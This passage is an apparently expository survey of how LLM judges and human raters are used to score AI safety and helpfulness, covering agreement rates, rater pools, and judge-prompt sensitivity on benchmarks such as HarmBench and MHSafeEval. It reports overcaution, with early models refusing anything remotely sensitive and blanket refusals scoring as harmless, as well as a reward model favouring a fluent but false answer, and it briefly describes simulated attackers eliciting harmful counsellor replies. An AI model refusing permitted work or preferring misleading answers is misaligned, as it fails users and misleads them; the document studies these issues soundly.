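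Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o mini was perfectly consistent on the safety of the advice responses, but only because it gave every response the same label in all six languages. Its alpha is undefined because the labels never varied, so its consistency doesn't show that it can tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower raw consistency of 80.0%, with an alpha of 0.58.

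Judges' verdicts on refusals of the violence prompts were the most stable across languages, with an alpha of at least 0.86 for every judge. For the advice prompts, verdicts on explanations were fairly stable, as were most judges' verdicts on warnings. Verdicts on cultural sensitivity were the least reliable overall. This pattern makes sense because a refusal or an explanation is visible in the text, while judging safety and cultural sensitivity requires interpretation.

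Judges may also be worse at detecting what a response leaves out than what it contains. When the researchers read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, they found that the model had labeled one response without warnings unsafe in Hindi but safe in English.

In another test, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write ten variations of each advice response. The judges' alphas for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Some of the differences in a judge's scores may be reasonable, because the variations included a more enthusiastic version and a more cautious one, and the cautious one could be safer.

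### A test set where most answers are harmful

The opposite imbalance causes the same problem. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested AI counsellors with simulated clients who tried to elicit harmful replies and changed their approach if they failed. GPT-4o mini graded the severity of harm from 1 to 5, and a grade of 2 or more counted as harmful. By this standard, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the eight models.

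To check the judge, Lee and colleagues had two experts independently grade 100 dialogues without seeing the judge's grades. They excluded a dialogue from the comparison with an expert if that expert graded it neutral rather than "harmful" or "not harmful". GPT-4o mini agreed with expert A on 86.8% of the remaining dialogues (kappa 0.33) and with expert B on 80.0% (kappa 0.39).

The published precision and recall are enough to work out the counts behind these figures.

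| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Called harmful by the expert | 82 | 67 |
| Of these, also called harmful by the judge | 75 (91.5%) | 63 (94.0%) |
| Called not harmful by the expert | 9 | 23 |
| Of these, also called not harmful by the judge | 4 (44%) | 9 (39%) |
| Judge's agreement with the expert | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreement of a judge that always says "harmful" | 90.1% | 74.4% |

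A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A more often than GPT-4o mini did. GPT-4o mini's recall was over 90%, but high recall is easy to get when most of the dialogues are harmful. It did much worse on the dialogues that the experts considered acceptable, calling more than half of them harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the grades "align well with expert human judgment". The evidence supports this for harmful dialogues but is weak for acceptable ones, where the comparison with expert A rests on only nine cases.

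Excluding the neutral verdicts probably raised the agreement rates, just as excluding ties does. A judge that can only output "harmful" or "not harmful" never matches a neutral verdict. If Lee and colleagues had counted those dialogues as misses, agreement would have been 79% with expert A and 72% with expert B. That scoring would be harsh, but the published percentages leave out the dialogues an expert couldn't decide on, which are presumably among the hardest.

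The choice of reference label matters here too. In a third comparison, Lee and colleagues used the 86 dialogues on which both experts gave a clear verdict, and counted a dialogue as harmful only if both experts called it harmful. Agreement was 77.9%. Under this rule, 24 dialogues counted as not harmful, although expert A had called at least 15 of them harmful.

When a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, graded the same counsellors' replies, its grades matched GPT-4o mini's for only 41% to 62% of them, depending on which model was the counsellor. High attack success rates from one judge are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how another judge would have graded the same replies.

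### Refusals that count as harmless

The easiest way for a model to score well on harmlessness is to refuse. Bai and colleagues observed that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good score on red-teaming prompts. Some of their early models over-learned this behavior, giving the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive and recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

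The conflict also shows up in agreement rates. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models only on helpfulness comparisons, their accuracy on harmlessness comparisons was far below 50%, which means they often gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. Training only on harmlessness gave similarly poor results on helpfulness. Reward models trained on a mixture of both could do well on both, and larger models were less affected by changes in the mixture.

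A single percentage that combines harmlessness and helpfulness depends on how much each one counts. Suppose a reserved model gives harmless answers 99% of the time and helpful ones 60% of the time, while a more forthcoming model scores 93% and 80%. With equal weights, the reserved model gets 79.5% and the forthcoming one 86.5%. If harmlessness counts four times as much as helpfulness, the reserved model gets 91.2% and the forthcoming one 90.4%. Changing the weights alone reverses the ranking and raises both scores above 90%.

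Dai and colleagues met the same problem in training. They tried seven fixed weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the extreme ones improved one quality at the expense of the other. The moderate ones did better, but not as well as their own method, which aims for the most helpful model whose average harm score stays below a limit. An evaluation could similarly set a minimum harmless rate and compare helpfulness only among the models that reach it.

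A harmless rate counts unnecessary refusals as successes. For example, refusing to explain how to kill a computer process harms nobody, so the response counts as harmless. A model that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100%. To detect unnecessary refusals, evaluators need to measure how often the model refuses prompts it should answer.

Helpfulness comparisons can reveal some of what the harmless rate misses. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models looked for a legitimate need behind a sensitive prompt and revised their answers to meet it. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, then compared the revised answers with the originals. For Qwen3.5 27B on a set of 939 sensitive prompts, Gemma rated every pair a tie on harmlessness, but the revised answers won 70.1% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 3.7%.

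Manoranjan and colleagues checked this judge against the majority of three crowdworkers on 50 pairs. It agreed with them on 75.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and 81.6% of the harmlessness comparisons. In the main experiments, the judge called more than 90% of harmlessness comparisons ties. If the 50 pairs were similar, the higher harmlessness figure may mostly reflect how often the crowdworkers also saw no difference, rather than better judgment of harm.

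A harmlessness percentage also depends on whether refusal is the only response counted as correct. Manoranjan and colleagues tested their retrained models on 200 prompts that XSTest, a set of test prompts, labels as ones a model should refuse. The retrained Qwen3.5 9B refused 163 of them, and a separate safety classifier rated its answers to the other 37 as safe. The model scores 81.5% if only refusals count as correct and 100% if safe answers count too.

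For example, when another retrained model, Phi-4, was asked about the process for "terminating people I don't like", it declined and then explained how to dismiss employees properly. One classifier counted this as complying with the request, and the other counted it as safe. These XSTest results cover only prompts that call for refusal, so they don't show how often the models refuse harmless prompts.

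## How often do people agree with one another, and who are they?

When two people compare the same two answers from a language model, they usually choose the same one 60% to 80% of the time. This rate is the natural comparison for a judge's agreement rate. It depends on how close the two answers are, how the developer chose the raters and whether the raters have talked to each other.

### Measurements since 2020

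In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. They counted a comparison only when both people had a preference, so chance agreement was 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, which were between a summary from a simpler model and one by the post's author. After discussing the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

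The rise from 65% to 80% comes from the choice of pairs. The 95% is harder to interpret because people discussed their verdicts. Discussion lets one person point out an invented detail that the other missed, but it also lets the more persistent person win. Either way, the verdicts are no longer independent, so the 95% doesn't measure how often two people would agree if each worked alone.

OpenAI's hired raters agreed with one another on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. On a subset with more labels from researchers, the hired raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are two and four points, respectively, so the difference isn't good evidence that the raters agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

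Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which moved from summaries to the much wider range of requests that OpenAI's customers send. About 40 contractors provided the training data after passing a test of their ability to spot harmful content and their sensitivity to different groups' preferences. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired through the same vendors but didn't screen, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is larger than the reported margins of error. The reason isn't obvious, but perhaps the screened raters noticed more problems in each answer and so had more to weigh.

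In 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on about 320 samples from the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier. OpenAI had trained its raters to agree with its researchers and dismissed the weakest performers, while Anthropic had picked crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and let them decide what "helpful" meant. This difference probably explains some of the gap between 63% and 77%, but the tasks also differed, and Anthropic suspected that its samples were unusually difficult.

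Recent figures are similar when the question calls for an overall judgment. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time in 2025, and two clinicians in a 2026 study, discussed below, agreed on 74% of the items they graded. PairPref's annotators reached 99.25% agreement, but on a much narrower question. The wording of the question seems to matter more than the raters' expertise.

### One rater, a majority or a unanimous vote

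The choice of reference label can change an agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair in a test set, 80% of the rater pool would choose response A and 20% would choose response B. Two randomly picked raters would both choose A on 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose B on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so human-human agreement would be 68%.

Now add a judge that always chooses A.

| Reference label | Calculation | Judge's agreement |
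|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.8 | 80% |
| Majority of three | 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 | 89.6% |
| Majority of five | 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 94.2% |
| Three raters, unanimous pairs only | 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) | 98.5% |

The 98.5% covers only 52% of the pairs, because the evaluator drops the 48% on which the three raters disagree. On the remaining pairs, the judge is wrong only when all three raters happen to come from the 20% who prefer B.

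Real tests shuffle the responses, so this judge represents one that always picks the response most people prefer. No judge can beat its 80% against single raters, because any judge has to choose one response and will disagree with the people who prefer the other.

A judge can score above 68% without always picking the popular response. If it picks that response on 90% of pairs, it agrees with one rater 74% of the time, with the majority of three raters 81.7% of the time, and with three unanimous raters 88.8% of the time. Its agreement with one rater falls to 68% if it picks the popular response on 80% of pairs, as a typical rater does.

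As on MT-Bench, human raters score higher when their own votes count toward the majority. In this example, they score 84% against the majority vote of three people that include them, and 73.8% against the majority vote of three other people. The 73.8% is the fair comparison for the judge's 89.6%.

### Is human-human agreement a ceiling?

It is tempting to treat human-human agreement as the highest score a judge could reach, but in the example above the limit was 80%, not 68%. More generally, suppose two raters drawn at random agree on a share *a* of two-way comparisons. The best possible judge would then agree with individual raters at a rate somewhere between *a* and

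(1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2.

The upper limit applies when people split in the same proportion on every pair, as they did in the example, and the lower limit applies when every pair is either unanimous or split exactly in half. No judge can do better than chance on an even split, because half the raters will disagree with whatever it chooses.

InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the best possible judge would score between 72.6% and 83.6%. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time. This is human-level performance in the sense that the models agreed with the raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Without knowing how the raters' votes were spread across the pairs, though, we can't tell whether the models were almost perfect at predicting the popular choice or still had as many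 as 11 points to gain.

*ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2024) illustrates how much the reference label matters. It describes a large collection of GPT-4's grades for other models' answers, intended as a substitute for human feedback. To check how well GPT-4 matched people, the researchers asked three students to compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Two students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time on average (54.7%, 55.4% and 58.1% for the three pairings). GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time.

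GPT-4 was thus 3.6 points ahead of the students when both were compared with individuals. Comparing GPT-4 with the majority label instead raised its score by another 8.9 points, even though its verdicts were the same. This was similar to the 9.6-point rise in the invented example. A reader who compared 68.6% with 56.1% would see a lead of more than 12 points, most of it due to the label. Given how often the students agreed, a judge that always chose the most popular verdict could have matched individuals up to about 72% of the time, so GPT-4 probably had plenty of room to improve.

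Cui and colleagues also report that the students each matched a majority between 60.3% and 63.3% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable with GPT-4's 68.6%, because each student was compared with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4, while GPT-4 was compared with the majority of three people. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences". It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-4 matched the group's choice more often than it matched a single student's, but any judge that leans toward popular answers would do the same.

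Similarly, on Anthropic's 320 samples, the company's largest reward model agreed with its researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though the model was trained on crowdworkers' choices. A model trained on thousands of choices can average out individual workers' mistakes and quirks, so it can agree with the researchers more often without understanding the answers better than the workers do.

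If a judge agrees with human raters more often than they agree with one another, it predicts the raters' preferences better than a randomly chosen rater does. That can be very useful, but it isn't evidence that the judge has better judgment than people. If most raters believe a confidently stated error and prefer the answer that contains it, the judge's agreement score rises when it prefers that answer too.

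Anthropic's reward model also made errors that are surprising given its score. On a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harm, the model chose the better response 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%, according to another research team. In its three most confident errors, it preferred a polished but misleading response to an honest admission of ignorance. For a prompt about how American presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). Anthropic considered the other response better because it apologised for not knowing.

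### Researchers and the people they hire

In both of its later studies, OpenAI tried to solve a problem that had come up in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters from the company Scale AI to choose the best of four texts. In one task, the texts continued a story, and the best was the most positive and happy. In the other, they summarized a Reddit post. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample of the same items. Two people choosing at random would have agreed 25% of the time.

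| Who was compared | Happiest continuation | Best summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The appendix gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of hired raters, but the main text gives them as the agreement between researchers and hired raters.

On the story task, the hired raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other. One would expect this if everyone had roughly the same idea of a happy ending and the hired raters were less careful. On the summaries, the hired raters agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, so they may have shared a standard of their own. The margins of error for comparisons with researchers are about five points, so neither pattern is certain.

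Other evidence from the study supports the idea of a separate standard for summaries. The hired raters strongly preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, even over summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is easy to check for accuracy. The researchers suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which let them work quickly. Collecting more votes from the same pool would have made the majority label more stable without bringing it closer to what the researchers wanted.

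For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters. New raters practised on comparisons that the researchers had already labelled, and sometimes immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They then answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. The raters' 77% agreement with the researchers partly results from this training. It shows that the raters had learned what OpenAI meant by a good summary, but strangers reading the same summaries might have agreed with the raters less.

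Training raters this way makes sense for applying one definition of quality consistently. It is less suitable for finding out what the public prefers, because it removes raters who consistently see things differently.

### Which people?

The groups of raters behind these figures were small. In 2020, 21 of OpenAI's raters answered a voluntary survey. Among those who responded, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, two thirds were under 40, and nobody was over 60. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

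OpenAI also tested whether its reward models had merely learned the habits of particular people. It divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% for raters in the training groups to 69.6% for those in the held-out group. This is good evidence that the reward models could predict the choices of new raters from the same pool, but we can infer little from it about people OpenAI would not have recruited.

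People in a pool can agree more often because the pool leaves some groups out, so high agreement doesn't show that a pool is representative. For example, two groups might compare a blunt answer with a tactful one, with 90% of the first group and 30% of the second preferring the blunt answer. Two people from the first group would then agree 82% of the time, two from the second 58%, and one from each 34%. A pool drawn only from the first group would have higher human-human agreement (82%) than a pool drawn equally from both (52%), even though the mixed pool represents the two groups better.

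The mix also determines which answer counts as correct. If the first group makes up 80% of the pool, 78% of the pool prefers the blunt answer. If it makes up only 20%, that share falls to 42%, and the reference label will usually be the tactful answer. The same verdicts from a judge could therefore score high with the first pool and low with the second.

Detecting differences between groups of raters takes many more votes per item than the usual three. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the DICES dataset so that researchers can see whether verdicts vary with raters' age, gender, ethnicity or country. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 people in the United States judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. In another, raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations.

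Even with 100 raters per conversation, the estimate for each group of raters is imprecise. If a group has 25 raters and about half of them call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that share is 10 percentage points. Differences between groups are therefore much easier to establish across hundreds of conversations than on one.

PRISM, a dataset from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), covers far more countries. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries held around 8,000 live conversations with 21 language models, scored the responses and answered questions about themselves. Because participants chose what to talk about, the dataset shows what different people want from a model as well as how they rate it. But they were usually rating different responses, so if people in two countries give different scores, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things.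 PRISM is therefore not well suited to calculating human-human agreement, but DICES is, because many people rated the same conversation.

### A strict clinician and a lenient one

Two people from the same profession can also give a judge very different results. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and had four models reply. A reply passed if it recognised that information was missing, asked for it or was suitably cautious, and failed if it answered confidently as if nothing were missing.

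Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on 37, or 74%, with a kappa of 0.47. One passed 52% of the replies and the other 70%. These figures imply that they both passed the same 24 replies and both failed the same 13. Of the 13 replies they disagreed on, the lenient clinician passed 11 and the strict one only 2. Random slips would probably have been divided more evenly, so the clinicians seem to have had different standards for how cautious a reply should be.

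Four language models also graded the 50 replies, and the published error counts give their agreement with each clinician.

| Judge | Replies passed | Agreement with the strict clinician | Agreement with the lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 78% | 76% |

With the strict clinician's grades as reference labels, Grok 4.3 is the best judge by six points, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for last. With the lenient clinician's grades, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tie for first. The choice of clinician also changes how biased the judges appear. All four judges passed clearly more replies than the strict clinician did, but only GPT-5.5 passed clearly more than the lenient one.

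Grok 4.3 agreed with each clinician more often than the clinicians agreed with each other. It passed 66% of replies, which is between the two clinicians' pass rates, and a judge with a middle rate can agree with both people more often than they agree with each other. These figures don't show that Grok understood the missing information better than a clinician would.

The study covers only 50 replies, so a gap of two percentage points is a single reply. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, served as a third rater and agreed with the strict clinician on 47 of the 50. The majority verdict therefore nearly always matched the strict clinician's, and 54% of the replies passed. With a more lenient third rater, the "consensus" pass rate might have been closer to 70%. Afrasyab treats the majority as a secondary reference for this reason and reports the independent clinicians separately, which is more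 informative than a single combined figure.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

In one of the Reddit posts OpenAI used, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered more of her worries but claimed that she had doubts about trying dresses on, which she hadn't quite said. The second was accurate but missed most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. Stiennon and colleagues had told raters that there were no fixed rules for trading off coverage, accuracy and other qualities.

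With a majority label, the first summary counts as the right answer, and a judge that prefers the second is marked wrong. This is sensible if disagreement is mostly noise. People get tired, misread things and click the wrong button, and combining several votes cancels some of these mistakes.

The 2020 study gives some support to this view. Where several hired raters had compared the same summaries, taking the most common choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers had judged like other members of the same pool, the new figure could have ranged from 72%, if every pair had been either unanimous or evenly split, to about 78%, if every pair had leaned one way to the same degree. The actual 77% is near the top of this range, so most of the disputed pairs probably had a more popular choice.

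An agreement rate can't show why the minority disagreed. If 80% of votes go to A on every pair, everyone may prefer A and slip one time in five, or four fifths of the raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B. Human-human agreement is 68% in both cases. Averaging the votes removes mistakes in the first case, but in the second it removes the views of a fifth of the raters. A researcher can tell the cases apart only by following the same raters across many items or showing them the same item twice. The 11-to-2 split between the clinicians looks more like a difference in views.

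In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues already doubted that more votes would solve the problem. They pointed out that honest raters, themselves included, struggled to be consistent when every option was flawed in a different way. They suggested asking a less ambiguous question, such as what is wrong with a summary. Two people who disagree about which flaw is worst may still agree that both flaws are real.

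Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that many items have more than one reasonable label and that forcing raters to pick one hides this. They recommend letting raters mark every label they consider acceptable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks, they found that the usual forced choice could lead an evaluator to select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

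In an invented example, two judges label 100 replies as harmful or harmless, and their scores are how often they match raters who had to choose one label. 60 of the replies are clear, and 40 could reasonably get either label. The first judge is right on 50 of the clear replies and matches the raters on 36 of the ambiguous ones, so it scores 86%. The second is right on all 60 clear replies but matches the raters on only 20 of the ambiguous ones, so it scores 80%. If either label counts as correct on the ambiguous replies, the first judge scores 90% and the second 100%. The first judge scored higher under forced choice because it happened to match the raters on 16 more ambiguous replies, which outweighed its 10 mistakes on the clear ones.

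Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correlation*, found that disagreement among people can make automatic judges look better than they are. When many items had mixed human labels, the judges appeared to match the majority about as well as people matched each other, or better. On items with more consistent human labels, the judges did much worse than people by the same comparison. They therefore recommend reporting results separately for items with low and high human disagreement.

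Suppose people always agree on clear pairs and split evenly on unclear ones, and a judge is right on 80% of the clear pairs. If 80 of 100 pairs are unclear, two people agree 60% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 56% of the time, close to the human rate. If only 20 are unclear, two people agree 90% of the time and the judge agrees with a person 74% of the time. The judge is equally accurate on clear pairs in both cases, but its mistakes lower its agreement rate less when fewer pairs are clear.

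Training and ranking eventually require a decision, as developers point out, but it can come after the labelling. A model has to give one answer and a leaderboard has to put one model first, but the labels don't have to record a single winner. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one vote per comparison, and trained the reward model so that the difference between two summaries' scores represented the log odds that a person would prefer the first. If 80% of people prefer the first, the ideal difference is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. If 55% do, it is about 0.20. The reward model can learn this from individual votes, without a majority label. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, so those labels contained useful information.

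The minority's preference mostly disappears at the next stage, when developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. An answer scores higher than the alternative whether 55% or 80% of people prefer it. The gap is smaller at 55%, but the scores don't record who the other 45% were or whether a different answer would serve them better.

Ranking models doesn't require a majority label for each pair of answers. If 60% of people prefer the new model's answer on each prompt, counting individual votes gives it a win rate of 60%. Taking the majority vote of three people on each prompt gives 64.8%, and with a very large panel the figure approaches 100%. The new model ranks first in every case, but only the 60% figure shows that 40% of people prefer the old model's answer.

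A single label is harder to avoid when someone has to act on one item, such as when a company must either show or block a reply. The company can still keep the individual votes. A 4–3 vote and a 7–0 vote may lead to the same action, but a judge that disagrees with the 4–3 majority makes a much smaller error than one that disagrees with the unanimous vote.

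## What changes when the judge changes?

Changing the judge's language model or instructions can change the percent alignment even when every response and human label stays the same.

### Setting up a judge

The evaluator picks a judge model and writes its prompt, which contains the user's question, one or two responses, the criteria and the format of the verdict. Each of these choices can affect the result.

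| Choice | Example | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 | Different models reach different verdicts, so they match the labels on different items |
| Wording | "senior AI safety evaluator" or "expert in AI safety assessment" | One wording can produce stricter verdicts, which lowers the harmless rate |
| Criteria | overall quality, or accuracy and completeness separately | The criteria can decide the winner when each response is better in some way |
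| Grading scale | 0–5 or 0–100 | The scale can change how many pairs count as ties |
| Order | response A first or second | The order can reverse the verdict on close pairs |

The grading scale can determine whether a comparison counts as a win or a tie. Suppose a judge would give one response 65% of the available points and another 80%, and the evaluator counts a win only if the grades differ by more than one point. On a scale of 0–10, the grades are 6.5 and 8, so the second response wins. On a scale of 0–5, they are 3.25 and 4, so the responses tie.

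### Fifty-four judges and one set of human scores

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) kept the responses and human scores fixed and changed the model used as the judge. Three trained annotators compared each of 1,994 responses with a correct answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 language models did the same task. Each model scored every response twice, with the order of the response and the correct answer swapped, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

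The researchers first checked whether each judge's scores correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. But correlation doesn't detect a constant error. A judge that scored every response 0.3 too low would still correlate perfectly with people. The researchers therefore also calculated each judge's kappa with the individual annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801. Only 27 judges agreed with the annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with one another, or more, so nine judges that passed the correlation test failed this one.

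Newer models didn't always do better. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation (0.880). The chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd (0.809), just ahead of the small Llama 3.1 8B (0.800).

Han and colleagues call 23 of the 27 judges "human-like" and the other four "super-consistent", because those four agreed with the annotators unusually often. That distinction is fragile because it depends on how much agreement varied among only three pairs of annotators. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while Bagel 34B counts as super-consistent with 0.804. The task was also easier than judging open-ended answers, since everyone could see the correct answer.

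### Twelve wordings of one safety prompt

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed its prompt. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests for harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer with 12 different prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half asked the judge to break the answer into individual claims and check each one, and half asked for a single overall assessment. Within each half, three prompts told the judge it was an expert and three used neutral language. This made four types of prompt, with three wordings of each.

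| Model that answered | Harmful answers, lowest to highest | Range across all 12 prompts | Largest range within one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
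| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The same answers from DeepSeek V3 could therefore receive a harmless rate of 86.7% or 62.5%. Most of the variation came from wording that looks interchangeable. On average, the range was 10.8 points within one type of prompt and 13.4 points across all 12. The third wording of each type generally gave the highest harmful rates. In one type, the third wording described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the first described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

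The ranking of the six models changed less than their percentages did. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The mean tau was 0.89. If there were no ties, two rankings agreed on the order of 94.5% of the 15 model pairs on average, which is fewer than one reversed pair.

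Those reversals mostly involved models in the middle of the ranking. Sonnet 4.6 ranked as safer than GLM-5 with all six prompts for checking individual claims, but GLM-5 ranked as safer with two of the overall-assessment prompts. To see how much this depended on the choice of requests, Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats. The order of GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 83.6% of these samples, the order of Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.9%, and the order of GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in 55.8%.

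DeepSeek V3 always ranked as the least safe. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's first place as stable, but GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 changed places in 51.5% of the samples. Sonnet 4.6's rank also calls for some caution because the model judged its own answers along with those of the other five.

The effect of wording depended heavily on the subject of the request.

| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Range across 12 prompts |
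|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. The harassment result gives little evidence about how robust the judge is, because the judge labeled no answers to harassment requests as harmful under any prompt.

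Copyright requests seem to account for most of the overall instability. They make up a quarter of the requests, so a 39.6-point change in their harmful rate moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The six models' average harmful rate varied by about 12 points. If the category figures combine all six models, as they appear to, the average for the other 300 requests can't have varied by more than about 3.5 points. A benchmark without copyright requests might have looked much less sensitive to wording.

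Zhang also tried three judge models, but gave each of them different prompts. On matching prompts, Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest of the three. GLM-5 judged with all the third wordings and called 14.2% of answers harmful, while Sonnet 4.6 called about 17% harmful with the same wordings in the main experiment. MiniMax M2 called 8.6% harmful, compared with about 11.6% for Sonnet 4.6 on the prompts MiniMax M2 used. Sonnet 4.6's own rate in the three-judge comparison was lower, at 7.9%, but it came from different prompts.

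Zhang's study shows that a harmless rate is hard to interpret without the judge's exact prompt. It can't show which prompt is most accurate, because it had no human labels.

### Grades out of 5, 10 or 100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models grade the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Graders could give fractions on all three scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if one side consistently gives higher grades.

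The ICC between the average human grade and the average model grade was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. But for the MT-Bench items, it was highest on 0–10 (0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100). Comparisons within a single benchmark are less certain because each has only 25 items.

The students also changed scales, so the differences may not come from the judges alone. The models' average grade was most reliable on the 0–10 scale (0.950), while the students' average grade was least reliable there (0.941). Agreement among the six male students fell particularly sharply, from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. The 0–10 scale may have been harder for some people to use consistently.

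Choosing a better model mattered more than choosing a better scale. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC with the human average was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a gap of 0.22, while the gap between the best and worst scales was only about 0.05. Even so, grades on different scales aren't interchangeable. With all grades converted to a common range, the models' grades for the same MT-Bench items had an average ICC of only 0.740 across the three scales, compared with 0.949 for items about toxic language.

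### What judges notice and what they value

Two judges can disagree because they assess a response's qualities differently or because they give those qualities different weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by having 21 language models choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

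When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute. In one example, about home workouts, 8 judges preferred one response and 11 preferred the other. All 19 found response B more specific, and every judge with a consistent view on insightfulness found response A more insightful. The judges apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

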